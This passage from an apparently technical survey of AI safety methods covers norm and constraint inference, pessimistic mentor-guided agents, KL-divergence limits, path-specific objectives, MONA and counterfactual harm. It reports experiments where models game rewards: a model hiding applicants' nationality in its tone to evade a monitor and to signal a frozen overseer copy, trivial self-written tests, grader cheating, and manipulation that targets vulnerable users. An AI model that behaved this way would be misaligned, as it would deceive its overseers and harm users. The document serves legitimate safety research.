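In the first experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents who followed five rules. It learned most of them within 300 steps, while earlier methods that learn habits by trial and error need millions. But it also learned many rules that nobody was following. After a quarter of the episode, it had found 25% of the real rules, and 47% of the rules it had adopted were real. By the end, it had found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of those it had adopted were real, which means that nine of its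 roughly thirteen rules were false.

Some of the false rules arose because the learner assessed each rule separately. Many candidate rules overlap, such as those that apply above 30% dirt and above 40% dirt, and the learner could not conclude that one of them already explained what it saw. Other errors resemble the wet courtyard. The cleaner kept the river from getting more than 55% dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move when it was that dirty and came to believe that nobody may. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

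The learner made the opposite mistake with a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, and often failed. The learner counted these failures as evidence that the duty did not exist, and after 300 steps gave it an average probability of only 0.4.

These errors occurred in a setting that favors the method. Every agent in the orchard values an apple at 1, so the learner's model of what the others want is nearly correct. The hospital robot, by contrast, would have to guess what people dislike about a courtyard.

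The remaining experiments used groups of agents. Agents with the five rules collected more reward and ruined fewer apple fields than agents without them, mostly because of the duty to clean. When old agents died and novices replaced them, prohibitions survived even with lifespans of 50 steps, but obligations could disappear even with lifespans of 600. A novice had only one other agent in its role to learn from. Every ten steps, the agents also redrew the set of rules they would follow, and they often abandoned a duty halfway through. In the last experiment, three learners started with no rules and gradually agreed on some, many of them useless, such as not moving while facing east. So agents that learn their specification from one another's conduct can settle on rules that no person wanted.

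### Constraints from demonstrations

Robotics researchers call a similar problem constraint inference. They usually assume that the demonstrator's goal is known, and attribute detours that the goal doesn't explain to constraints. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, compute a probability distribution over possible constraints instead of picking the single best one. According to a workshop version, *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, their method, BICRL, also works with partial demonstrations and imperfect demonstrators. It doesn't need a group of agents with shared rules, but it has no counterpart to the orchard's timed obligations. A follow-up by Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, uses groups of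 demonstrations that a person has ranked, so some violations can count as worse than others.

Learning constraints has an advantage over copying whole demonstrations because constraints carry over to new tasks. An imitator needs new expert demonstrations for every new task, as *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out. The hospital robot could apply a rule about the courtyard to a delivery that no staff member has ever made.

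### Language models as newcomers

Language models are trained on text that describes many human rules, so testing whether they can infer a rule from conduct requires rules that are absent from that text. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 invented, arbitrary rules, such as unusual shapes for a queue. It places a model in a simulated café or shop where six to ten agents interact, and a red cross marks any agent that breaks the rule. After 200 steps, the model has to complete tasks in new situations without breaking the rule. Claude Opus 5 did this in 55.3% of episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told the rule, it succeeded in 90.7% of episodes, so most of its original failures came from failing to infer the rule.

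The models learned most from their own violations, less from those of others, and almost nothing from watching others comply. An agent that learns this way would discover the rule about the contracts folder by deleting a contract. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep a certain distance from members of another group. It then saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but it dropped the rule only after one of its own moves was penalized. A Bayesian learner would have dropped it after the first of those 173 moves, because every real violation in NormGym draws a cross. Fine-tuning a small model raised its success on unfamiliar rules from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from others' conduct.

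Models can also mistake individual habits for rules. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a model as a newcomer in a debate where the other agents shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. Individual agents also had quirks that nobody enforced. The models copied the quirks along with the rule, and one described the rule as requiring the symbol, a second symbol and two odd words. Wynn and colleagues then capped answers at 200 words and added lengthy quirks, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying left less room for the answer. In comparable experiments, children copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The models kept copying, and their accuracy and compliance with the real rule fell steeply. All the rules in these two studies were deliberately arbitrary, so a model may do better with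 a rule whose purpose it can guess.

### An agent that respects precedent

A newcomer that cannot tell a rule from a habit could avoid doing anything new. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that does roughly this without a list of rules. The agent ranks a countable set of theories of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward across these theories.

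Such an agent would explore too little to learn much, so it has a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

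Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, and that the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, provided that checking for E is not too complex. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w)

the agent never causes E for the first time. Here w is the prior of the true theory, and c_E is defined through the theory's "twin". The twin agrees with the true theory until E happens, and after that predicts zero reward forever. The constant c_E is the twin's prior divided by the true theory's. As long as E has not happened, both theories predict the same observations, so the ratio between them never changes. If β is high enough, the twin very probably stays among the theories the agent considers, by the same argument that kept the true theory's posterior above a floor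 in the harm bound. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case reward of zero, and the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor.

For the file agent, E could be the deletion of a contract. The agent doesn't need to know whether the staff's restraint is a rule or a habit, or even that contracts matter. But it must be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.25 and the twin is a thousand times less probable than the truth, a 95% guarantee requires β to be 0.9999875. The guarantee also covers only events that haven't happened before. Once a member of staff has deleted an expired contract, the theorem no longer covers deleting contracts in general. It still covers deleting a contract that is in force, but that event takes longer to describe, so its twin tends to have a lower prior.

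The agent's behaviour can differ from its mentor's. If the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and one action gives twice the reward of the other, the agent ends up choosing the better one more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter suggest that this may be welcome, because the agent has learned that it can do better than the mentor. The larger obstacle is that the agent is computationally tractable only with very simple sets of theories.

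### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models use a cheaper form of the same idea. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / π₀(a))

where π is the new policy and π₀ the original one, called the base policy. It is the average amount of evidence, per choice, that the actions came from the new policy and not the old. If the base policy never takes an action, any policy that sometimes does is infinitely far away.

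*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under a penalty for diverging from the base policy. This policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(reward / λ), where π₀ is the answer's probability under the base policy and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the base policy gives an answer a probability of 0.01, and a faulty reward function scores that answer at 1 and all others at 0. With λ = 0.1, the trained policy gives that answer more than 99% of the time.

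An answer with a probability of exactly zero under the base policy stays at zero under the same formula in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*.

Limiting an agent's divergence from a base policy would be a strong safeguard if the base policy were the trusted person, but it is only a prediction of that person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this matters. Suppose the staff would never delete a contract, but an imitator trained only on their logs gives deletion a probability of 1%. The imitator is still an excellent predictor of the staff, with a divergence of about 0.01. An agent that deletes contracts 1% of the time then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the staff.

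Their main theorem shows that the gap is widest in new situations. Every theory of how the demonstrator behaves has a twin that predicts the same behavior until some event E first happens, and reward-maximizing behavior from then on. The twin's program is Δ bits longer, so its prior is lower by a factor of at most 2^Δ. Data from before E cannot distinguish the two theories, so a Bayesian imitator has to give the twin some weight. Once E happens, the agent can act as the twin predicts. This adds only about Δ bits of divergence in total, however long the agent continues. If Δ is 20, that is about 14 nats (the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits).

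The same construction protects Cohen and Hutter's agent, but here it has the opposite effect. In their case, the twin predicts disaster after E, so the pessimistic agent avoids E. In this case, the twin is a reckless demonstrator, and an imitator that averages over theories gives some probability to the twin's reckless actions.

More training data barely helps. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable theory, which no real model does. It matters only where near-maximal reward is a bad outcome, which Cohen and colleagues argue is plausible for capable agents with imperfect rewards.

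### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking with a student. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. The agent's reward was an automatic classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. They capped the agent's total divergence from the base policy at either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, instead of penalizing it.

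With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. Its silence tends to produce an empty reply from the student, which counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns. After that, the base model itself predicted more silence, so the agent could stay silent while using almost no more of it. With 10 nats it did the same, less consistently. A budget of 10 nats is enough to commit to behaviour that the base model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained base model to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time.

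The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can steer an imitator into simple behaviour with little penalty. It doesn't test the claim about unprecedented events. Silence is also a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to the reward it earns.

Later tests with language models show that the penalty is hard to set. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against a weak automatic judge exploited its errors to a similar degree at every penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1. In the coding tasks of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a heavier penalty stopped models from cheating the grader, which they otherwise did up to half the time. But their accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's, so the penalty also removed most of the benefit of training.

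### An imitator that leaves gaps

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit and changing the imitator. The new imitator uses only the theories of the demonstrator that pass the α test from the harm bound, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those theories assigns. Suppose two theories of the staff remain. In one, the staff never delete an old contract, and in the other, they do so 30% of the time. The lowest probabilities are 0 for deleting and 0.7 for keeping. The imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

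If the true theory is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. An agent within a given distance of this imitator is therefore at least as close to the demonstrator, a guarantee the ordinary imitator lacked. The requests for help become rare over time. However, nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend substituting an ensemble of ordinary models where a catastrophe is possible.

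Developers can also apply pessimism to the reward. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a reward model trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers made the KL penalty unnecessary, and policies trained without the penalty did better. This removes one reason to stay close to the base policy, but the approach depends on the reward model covering everything the staff care about, including rules they never mention.

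Asking for help doesn't fully settle whether a rule forbids crossing the courtyard either, because the person who steps in shows the robot what to do but not why. If they send the robot the long way round, it still cannot tell whether they were following a rule or avoiding the wet.

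## Permitting an outcome by one causal route and not another

Some rules allow a result by one causal route and forbid it by another, as in the earlier case of a recommender system that gains reward by shifting its users' preferences. On a news site, a count of clicks cannot distinguish finding items that readers like from changing what they like. A limit on the probability of harm can distinguish them only after someone has decided which changes of taste are harmful. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid that decision by training the agent on a score that excludes gains made through the forbidden route.

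Suppose the recommender can show a reader either an informative item, which does not change the reader's tastes, or a provocative item, which does. The figures are invented.

| Item | Clicks if tastes stay the same | Clicks if tastes have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 5 | 2 |
| Provocative | 4 | 7 |

The provocative item earns 7 clicks, 4 directly and 3 by changing the reader's tastes, while the informative item earns 5. Ordinary training on clicks therefore favors the provocative item. If the score is instead calculated with the reader's tastes as they would have been without the item's influence, the informative item wins by 5 to 4. This method tries to produce an agent that has nothing to gain by leaving the permitted region, rather than blocking actions as a guardrail does.

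### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a causal model with three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent the quantities it is meant to maximise, and chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow into a decision node means the agent can observe the variable at the arrow's tail before choosing. All other arrows represent causal influence. The recommender's diagram has a decision A (the item), a chance node Z (the reader's tastes) and a utility U (the clicks), with arrows from A to Z, from Z to U, and from A to U.

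An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if influencing X is part of how it obtains its utility. To make this exact, write X(a) for the value X would take if the agent chose action a. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation s and some alternative action a for which

E[U_{X(a)} | s] ≠ E[U | s]

The right side is the utility the agent expects from its optimal policy. The left side is the utility it would expect if it acted the same way but X took the value it would have under a. For the recommender trained on clicks, the optimal choice is the provocative item, which gets 7 clicks. Showing that item to a reader with the tastes that the informative item would produce gets 4. The two numbers differ, so the recommender has a control incentive on tastes.

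The arrows in a diagram are also enough to test whether a control incentive is possible. A diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. The arrows don't show how strong an incentive is. In the online lecture example of Carey and colleagues, the teacher may have a control incentive on attendance, but not on student illness, because the decision cannot influence illness even though illness affects attendance.

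### Holding tastes at a default

A recommender rewarded only for clicks still has an incentive to change users' tastes, because its recommendations can affect clicks through those tastes. Writing a better reward would mean ranking people's tastes, which may be impossible or improper.

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment "delicate state" if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs may qualify because there may be no acceptable ranking of them. An asset's market price may qualify because deliberately influencing it can be illegal. The hardware that computes an agent's reward may also qualify, because an agent that has altered it may no longer receive the penalty for doing so.

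The path-specific objective scores each action by the utility it would bring if the delicate state Z developed as it would have under a default action ā:

J(a) = E[U_{a, Z(ā)}]

Everything outside Z responds to the real action a. For the recommender, let the default ā be the informative item, which leaves tastes unchanged. Then J is 5 for the informative item and 4 for the provocative one. The formula comes from Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect, the idea behind the lecture example. Pearl's effect is J(a) minus the utility of the default, which is 0 for the informative item and −1 for the provocative one. Subtracting the same amount from every action doesn't change which one is best.

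In the diagram that corresponds to this score, no arrow leads from the item to tastes, so by the path test the agent has no control incentive on them. When the agent makes a series of decisions, the objective must also remove the arrows from loyalty to later tastes, because an item might make a reader more loyal to the site, and a loyal reader's tastes might then change.

Designers can estimate Z(ā) by simulating how tastes would develop under some trusted policy, applying a rule for how tastes usually drift, or freezing tastes at their present value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If designers use the tastes that the agent's own policy would produce, the result is ordinary training.

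An experiment cannot easily replace the simulation. Nobody can show a reader the provocative item and also record how the same reader would have clicked if the item had not changed their tastes. Over several steps, even a randomised trial cannot in general recover the effect, because a variable such as loyalty transmits both the permitted and the forbidden influence. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rely on simulated environments or on further assumptions.

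### An ice cream and a news feed

In Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does this. A path-specific agent, whose training reward is calculated with the person's position held fixed, takes the long path because the short path is always blocked in that calculation. To check the result, they also computed a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for pushing the person. On that measure the ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1. They concede that a penalty for pushing would have been enough in a case this simple.

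Farquhar and colleagues then gave the path-specific agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident, then took the short path because it was clear. Its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty counted. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since the agent adapts to a change it did not try to cause.

The second experiment used a simulated recommender system from earlier research, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Neural networks chose the articles and earned a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more loyal and so appeared more often, and users became more interested in the topics they were shown. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks replaced the worst. This selection favors networks whose users have become more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users'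 tastes as delicate but allowed the networks to influence loyalty, and changed only the score used for selection. They ran 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds.

All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in tastes by a similar amount, though simulation under a trusted policy (here, random recommendations) slowed it slightly more. Accuracy did not fall noticeably, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Tastes still drifted, even when the recommender chose articles at random, because the simulated users come to like what they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift whether or not the recommender has an incentive to cause it.

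### Change as a side effect

As the drift under random recommendations suggests, the method's main weakness is that an agent with no incentive to change tastes may change them anyway. Suppose a third, alarming item earns 6 clicks with tastes unchanged, and also shifts the reader's tastes as much as the provocative item does. With tastes held at their default, it beats the informative item by 6 clicks to 5, and the shift does not affect its score.

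In a thesis, Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives this problem its own concept. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable W, relative to a baseline policy π₀, if every optimal policy π moves W by more than some distance c:

E[δ(W^π, W^π₀)] > c

Here W^π is the value of W under π, and δ measures distance. The graphical test for an impact incentive is easier to satisfy than the one for a control incentive. W and some utility node must both lie downstream of the decision, but W need not lie on a path from the decision to that utility node. A recommender trained on hypothetical clicks meets this condition when W is the reader's real tastes, because its choice of item affects both those tastes and the hypothetical clicks. The path-specific objective therefore removes the control incentive, but an impact incentive remains possible.

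Designers could subtract a penalty for every departure from the baseline. A penalty of 2 would bring the alarming item down to 4, below the informative one. But the penalty makes tastes part of what the agent maximises, so it restores a control incentive, this time to keep tastes where they are. Carey thinks this is right when designers know how the variable should behave, for instance if they want the recommender to counteract creators who push readers towards extremism. It is a poor fit when readers may welcome new interests. The penalty does have a practical advantage, because it can compare the distribution of tastes across many readers under two policies, which an experiment can measure. (Harm can also be defined by comparison with what would otherwise have happened, which is the subject of the next section.)

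Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom damage it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs might be stable in this way, since people already encounter influences from many directions. One bad example can show that a state is unstable, but stability is hard to prove and comes in degrees. The method is therefore better suited to a reward mechanism that breaks only under deliberate tampering than to tastes that shift with every article someone reads.

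### When the diagram is wrong

The path test works only if the causal graph includes every route the designers want to block. Suppose that only 1 of the provocative item's 3 extra clicks comes from changed tastes, and the other 2 come from a habit of checking the site late at night. If the designers hold tastes at their default but have not thought of the habit, the provocative item scores 4 + 2 = 6 and wins again, because the test has blocked only one of the two bad routes.

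As with the two models of the storage logs, data may not reveal the mistake. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a pair of diagrams that fit the same data under every policy but differ in their incentives. In the numerical version in Carey's thesis, a variable W copies the decision D, which is 0 or 1. The utility is W + D in one model and 2D in the other, so it is 0 or 2 in both. Only the first model has a path to the utility through W, so the agent has a control incentive on W only in that model. A later section covers whether an agent could learn such structure for itself.

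A designer who has described the environment correctly must still choose what counts as the agent. Carey describes a program that learns a table of how much reward each action brings and then picks the action with the highest entry. If the whole program is the agent, its diagram shows a control incentive on the future state. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest entry, the path behind that incentive disappears, although the machine and its effects are the same. A designer could therefore certify a harmful system by choosing a convenient definition of the agent.

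### Choosing the default

The default can decide which item wins, even though it looks like a technical setting. In the table, a reader whose tastes have already changed clicks 7 times on the provocative item and twice on the informative one. If the designers choose as their default whatever a typical rival site would show, and that would have changed the reader's tastes anyway, the provocative item wins by 7 clicks to 2.

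Readers' present tastes may already be the work of an earlier recommender, so freezing them at their present value is not necessarily neutral. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) raises this difficulty for any forecast that starts from existing users. Estimating what those users would have preferred under a different system from the start is a separate, harder problem. If the designers update the frozen value before each decision, they gain the adaptability that looked attractive after the accident by the river, but side effects also build up. Once the alarming item has shifted the reader's tastes, the shifted tastes become the new default, and the provocative item is the better choice from then on.

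In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that causal analysis cannot distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A recommender with no incentive to affect tastes has no reason to help him, while one that accidentally led him to like mushrooms would have benefited him. They propose that systems learn what people want their tastes to be and ask for consent before showing content likely to change those tastes. They acknowledge that a recommender could then influence these higher-order preferences instead.

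The method does involve a value judgement, and Farquhar and colleagues themselves call the choice of what counts as delicate a complicated ethical decision. But this judgement is smaller than the one it replaces, because the designers must say which tastes to compare with but don't have to say which are best. Their choice is also explicit, so a critic can recompute the scores under another default and see whether the highest-scoring option changes.

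### Language models

A chatbot in a long conversation could influence its user much as a recommender does. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalised models but warns that they might gradually move users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. Experiments support part of this worry. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and target those users while treating the others properly.

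The closest application of control incentives to training a language model is MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train each step of a task only on the reward for that step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. They prove that the agent then has a control incentive on the current state and its rewards but none on later ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates an incentive on all of them. MONA excludes causal routes according to time, so the designers need not list delicate variables or choose a default.

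In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues built the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model avoided the penalty but scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

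In a second experiment, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on good tests it had not seen.

The cheating returned in the loan task when the researchers automated the overseer's approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and using its result. The model being trained then learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summary. As with a badly chosen default, the approval depended on the consequences of the action, which reopened the causal path.

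MONA also cannot prevent misconduct that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattering the user in one reply. It may reduce performance, since it rules out good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues do not recommend it for present systems.

Other work on language models borrows parts of the approach. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) adds causal influence diagrams to an agent's prompts without changing its training objective. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tries to stop irrelevant features, such as an answer's length, from affecting a learned reward. It enforces only a statistical independence that is necessary but not sufficient for the reward to be free of their influence. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) trains models to answer alike when prompts differ only in irrelevant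 demographic details. This limits how those details influence the model, but does not address the model's own influence on delicate state.

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with its users' tastes or beliefs held at a default. Carey attributes the small number of practical uses to missing information. Designers need either the agent's own causal model of how it affects people or data on how tastes develop naturally. Most leading systems do not contain such a model in usable form, and the data is expensive to collect.

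Simulated users could supply some of that data. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a learned simulator that predicts how a user would respond to an item if their history had been different, for example if their five-star ratings had been one-star. A path-specific objective needs such predictions, although the paper cautions that the simulator is not a perfect predictor of human behaviour. The paper uses the simulator to train a recommender to maximise engagement.

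## Harm measured against what would have happened otherwise

A path-specific objective holds one part of the world as it would have been under a default action. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a similar comparison to define harm. An action harms a person to the extent that it leaves them worse off than they would have been, in the same case, under a default action. The harm bound treated harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, so it couldn't distinguish a loss the agent caused from one that would have happened anyway.

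### Two drugs with the same survival rate

Suppose half of the patients with a certain disease survive without treatment. Drug A saves 60% of those who would have died and hurts nobody. Drug B cures the disease in everyone but kills a random 20% of patients through an allergic reaction. The table gives deaths as a share of all patients.

| Without treatment, the patient would have | Share of patients | Deaths with drug A | Deaths with drug B |
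|---|---|---|---|
| Survived | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Died | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Both drugs give 80% survival, so an agent that looks only at survival has no reason to prefer either. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer drug A because it kills no one who would have lived without it. Of all patients given drug B, 10% die from it who would have lived without it.

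The definition captures the difference. Write a for the action, x for the situation, y for the actual outcome, ā for the default action and U for how well off the person is. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have brought. The probability is counterfactual, so it takes into account what actually happened to this patient. The maximum keeps cases in which the action helped from cancelling those in which it hurt.

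Let the default be no treatment, and let survival be worth 1 and death 0. A patient who died after taking drug B would have survived untreated with probability 0.5, so the harm is 0.5. For a patient who died after taking drug A, the harm is 0. Before treatment, the expected harm of drug B is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Richens and colleagues define benefit in the same way with the two utilities swapped, and prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. For drug A that is 0.3 − 0, and for drug B it is 0.4 − 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility sees a gain of 0.3 in both cases. To make the agent averse to harm, they subtract the harm a second time, with a weight λ:

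V = U − λh

With λ = 1, drug A scores 0.8 and drug B scores 0.7. Such an agent accepts an extra unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of benefit.

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment of Alice's with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can scale the investment up to twentyfold, cancel it and return her $80, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. It scales the investment or, if its risk aversion is high enough, cancels it, because it treats the market's swings as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant whose default is to leave the investment alone makes the trade once λ, the weight on harm, exceeds about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20.

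### When the mechanism changes and the statistics don't

A designer might try a simpler reward, such as one that counts deaths after drug B as worse than deaths after drug A. This leads to the right choice as long as drug B is the one that kills people who would otherwise have lived.

Suppose the patient population then changes so that drug A saves everyone who would have died but kills two in five of those who would have lived. Survival with drug A is still 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, but its harm has risen from 0 to 0.2. Drug B's effects are unchanged. An agent with the designer's reward continues to choose drug A, which now does twice as much harm as drug B. Retraining doesn't help, because the survival rates haven't changed. A reward that favoured drug B would have been wrong before the change, when drug A did no harm.

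Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Their result covers any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, including a reward learned from human feedback. For any such objective, if the person's preferences depend enough on outcomes and the agent has at least two alternatives to the default, some change in the environment makes a strictly harmful policy optimal. Under the harm-averse objective, a strictly harmful policy is never optimal.

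The theorem is a weaker objection to ordinary objectives than it sounds, because it assumes the harm-averse agent has the correct causal model of the changed environment. A harm-averse agent that had only the survival rates would have no reason to revise its old model, so it would also keep choosing drug A. It would need evidence about the mechanism, such as autopsies that show which patients died of the drug. The theorem shows that avoiding this kind of harm requires counterfactual knowledge, but it doesn't show how an agent could acquire that knowledge.

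### Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues applied their objective to the dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They took the dose curve from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which combined five randomised trials in which schizoaffective patients received a placebo or between 2 and 30 mg a day. The trials scored symptoms on a standard 30-item scale, with each item rated from 1 to 7. The average improvement over placebo peaked at 10.40 points (95% confidence interval 7.48 to 13.30) at 19.32 mg a day.

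With improvement in symptoms as the utility and a dose of zero as the default, a harm aversion of λ = 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg. The curve of improvement against dose is flat near its peak, so a slightly lower dose gives almost the same improvement. Giving up 0.2% of the improvement halved the expected harm, and giving up 2% cut it by 90%.

These percentages don't show how small the harm is. With the published parameters, Richens and colleagues' formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points at the peak dose, compared with an improvement of 10.4 points. This is why a weight of 100 changes the dose by only 2 mg.

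The model also leaves out most of the ways the drug could hurt someone. Its random effects describe how the dose curve differs between studies. Within the studies, individual patients' changes in score had standard deviations of about 18 to 29 points, but the calculation assumes that this variation would have been the same at any dose, so it cancels out. The model therefore leaves out patients whom the drug makes worse while it helps others. It also leaves out side effects that the symptom scale doesn't measure. Choosing a dose below the peak doesn't require counterfactuals, either. Crippa and Orsini calculate that 10.43 mg a day gives 80% of the maximum response, and note that drug developers often look for such a dose because side effects tend to come with high doses. The study shows that the objective can be computed for a realistic dose curve, but it is weak evidence that patients would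 be safer.

### What a trial cannot show

The harm of drug B was easy to calculate because the example specified who would have died anyway. A trial doesn't reveal this, since each patient either gets the drug or doesn't. If 50% survive untreated and 80% survive with the drug, the share of patients harmed can be anything from 0 to 20%. It cannot exceed 20%, because only 20% die with the drug. It can be 0, because the 80% who survive with the drug may include everyone who would have survived without it. With Y₀ and Y₁ for survival without and with the drug, the general limits are

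max{0, P(Y₀ = 1) − P(Y₁ = 1)} ≤ P(Y₀ = 1, Y₁ = 0) ≤ min{P(Y₀ = 1), P(Y₁ = 0)}

A larger trial would measure the 50% and the 80% more precisely, but it would not narrow the range of 0 to 20%. *What's the Harm?* (2022) gives the example of a website test in which 50% of users click, whether they see the old version or the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of the users start clicking and the other half stop.

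Data about individuals can narrow the range, and *What's the Harm?* derives the tightest limits that such data allows. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups.

| Group | Survival untreated | Survival with the drug | Largest possible share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Test negative | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| All patients | 50% | 80% | 5% |

Nobody in the first group dies with the drug, and only 10% of the second group would have lived without it. The limit for all patients falls from 20% to 5%.

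A monitor that has to keep the harmed share below 10% could therefore approve the drug with the blood test but not without it, unless it made further assumptions. It could assume that the drug never kills anyone who would have lived, but that is what the monitor is supposed to check. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit instead of the unknown harm, which guarantees that the agent never accepts more harm for a given benefit than λ allows. But drugs A and B have the same survival rates, so both would then count as harming up to 20% of patients, and the reason for preferring drug A would disappear.

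Richens and colleagues point out that in a simulation, a program can observe the counterfactual directly by running the same case again with the same random numbers and a different action.

### The car and the safety fence

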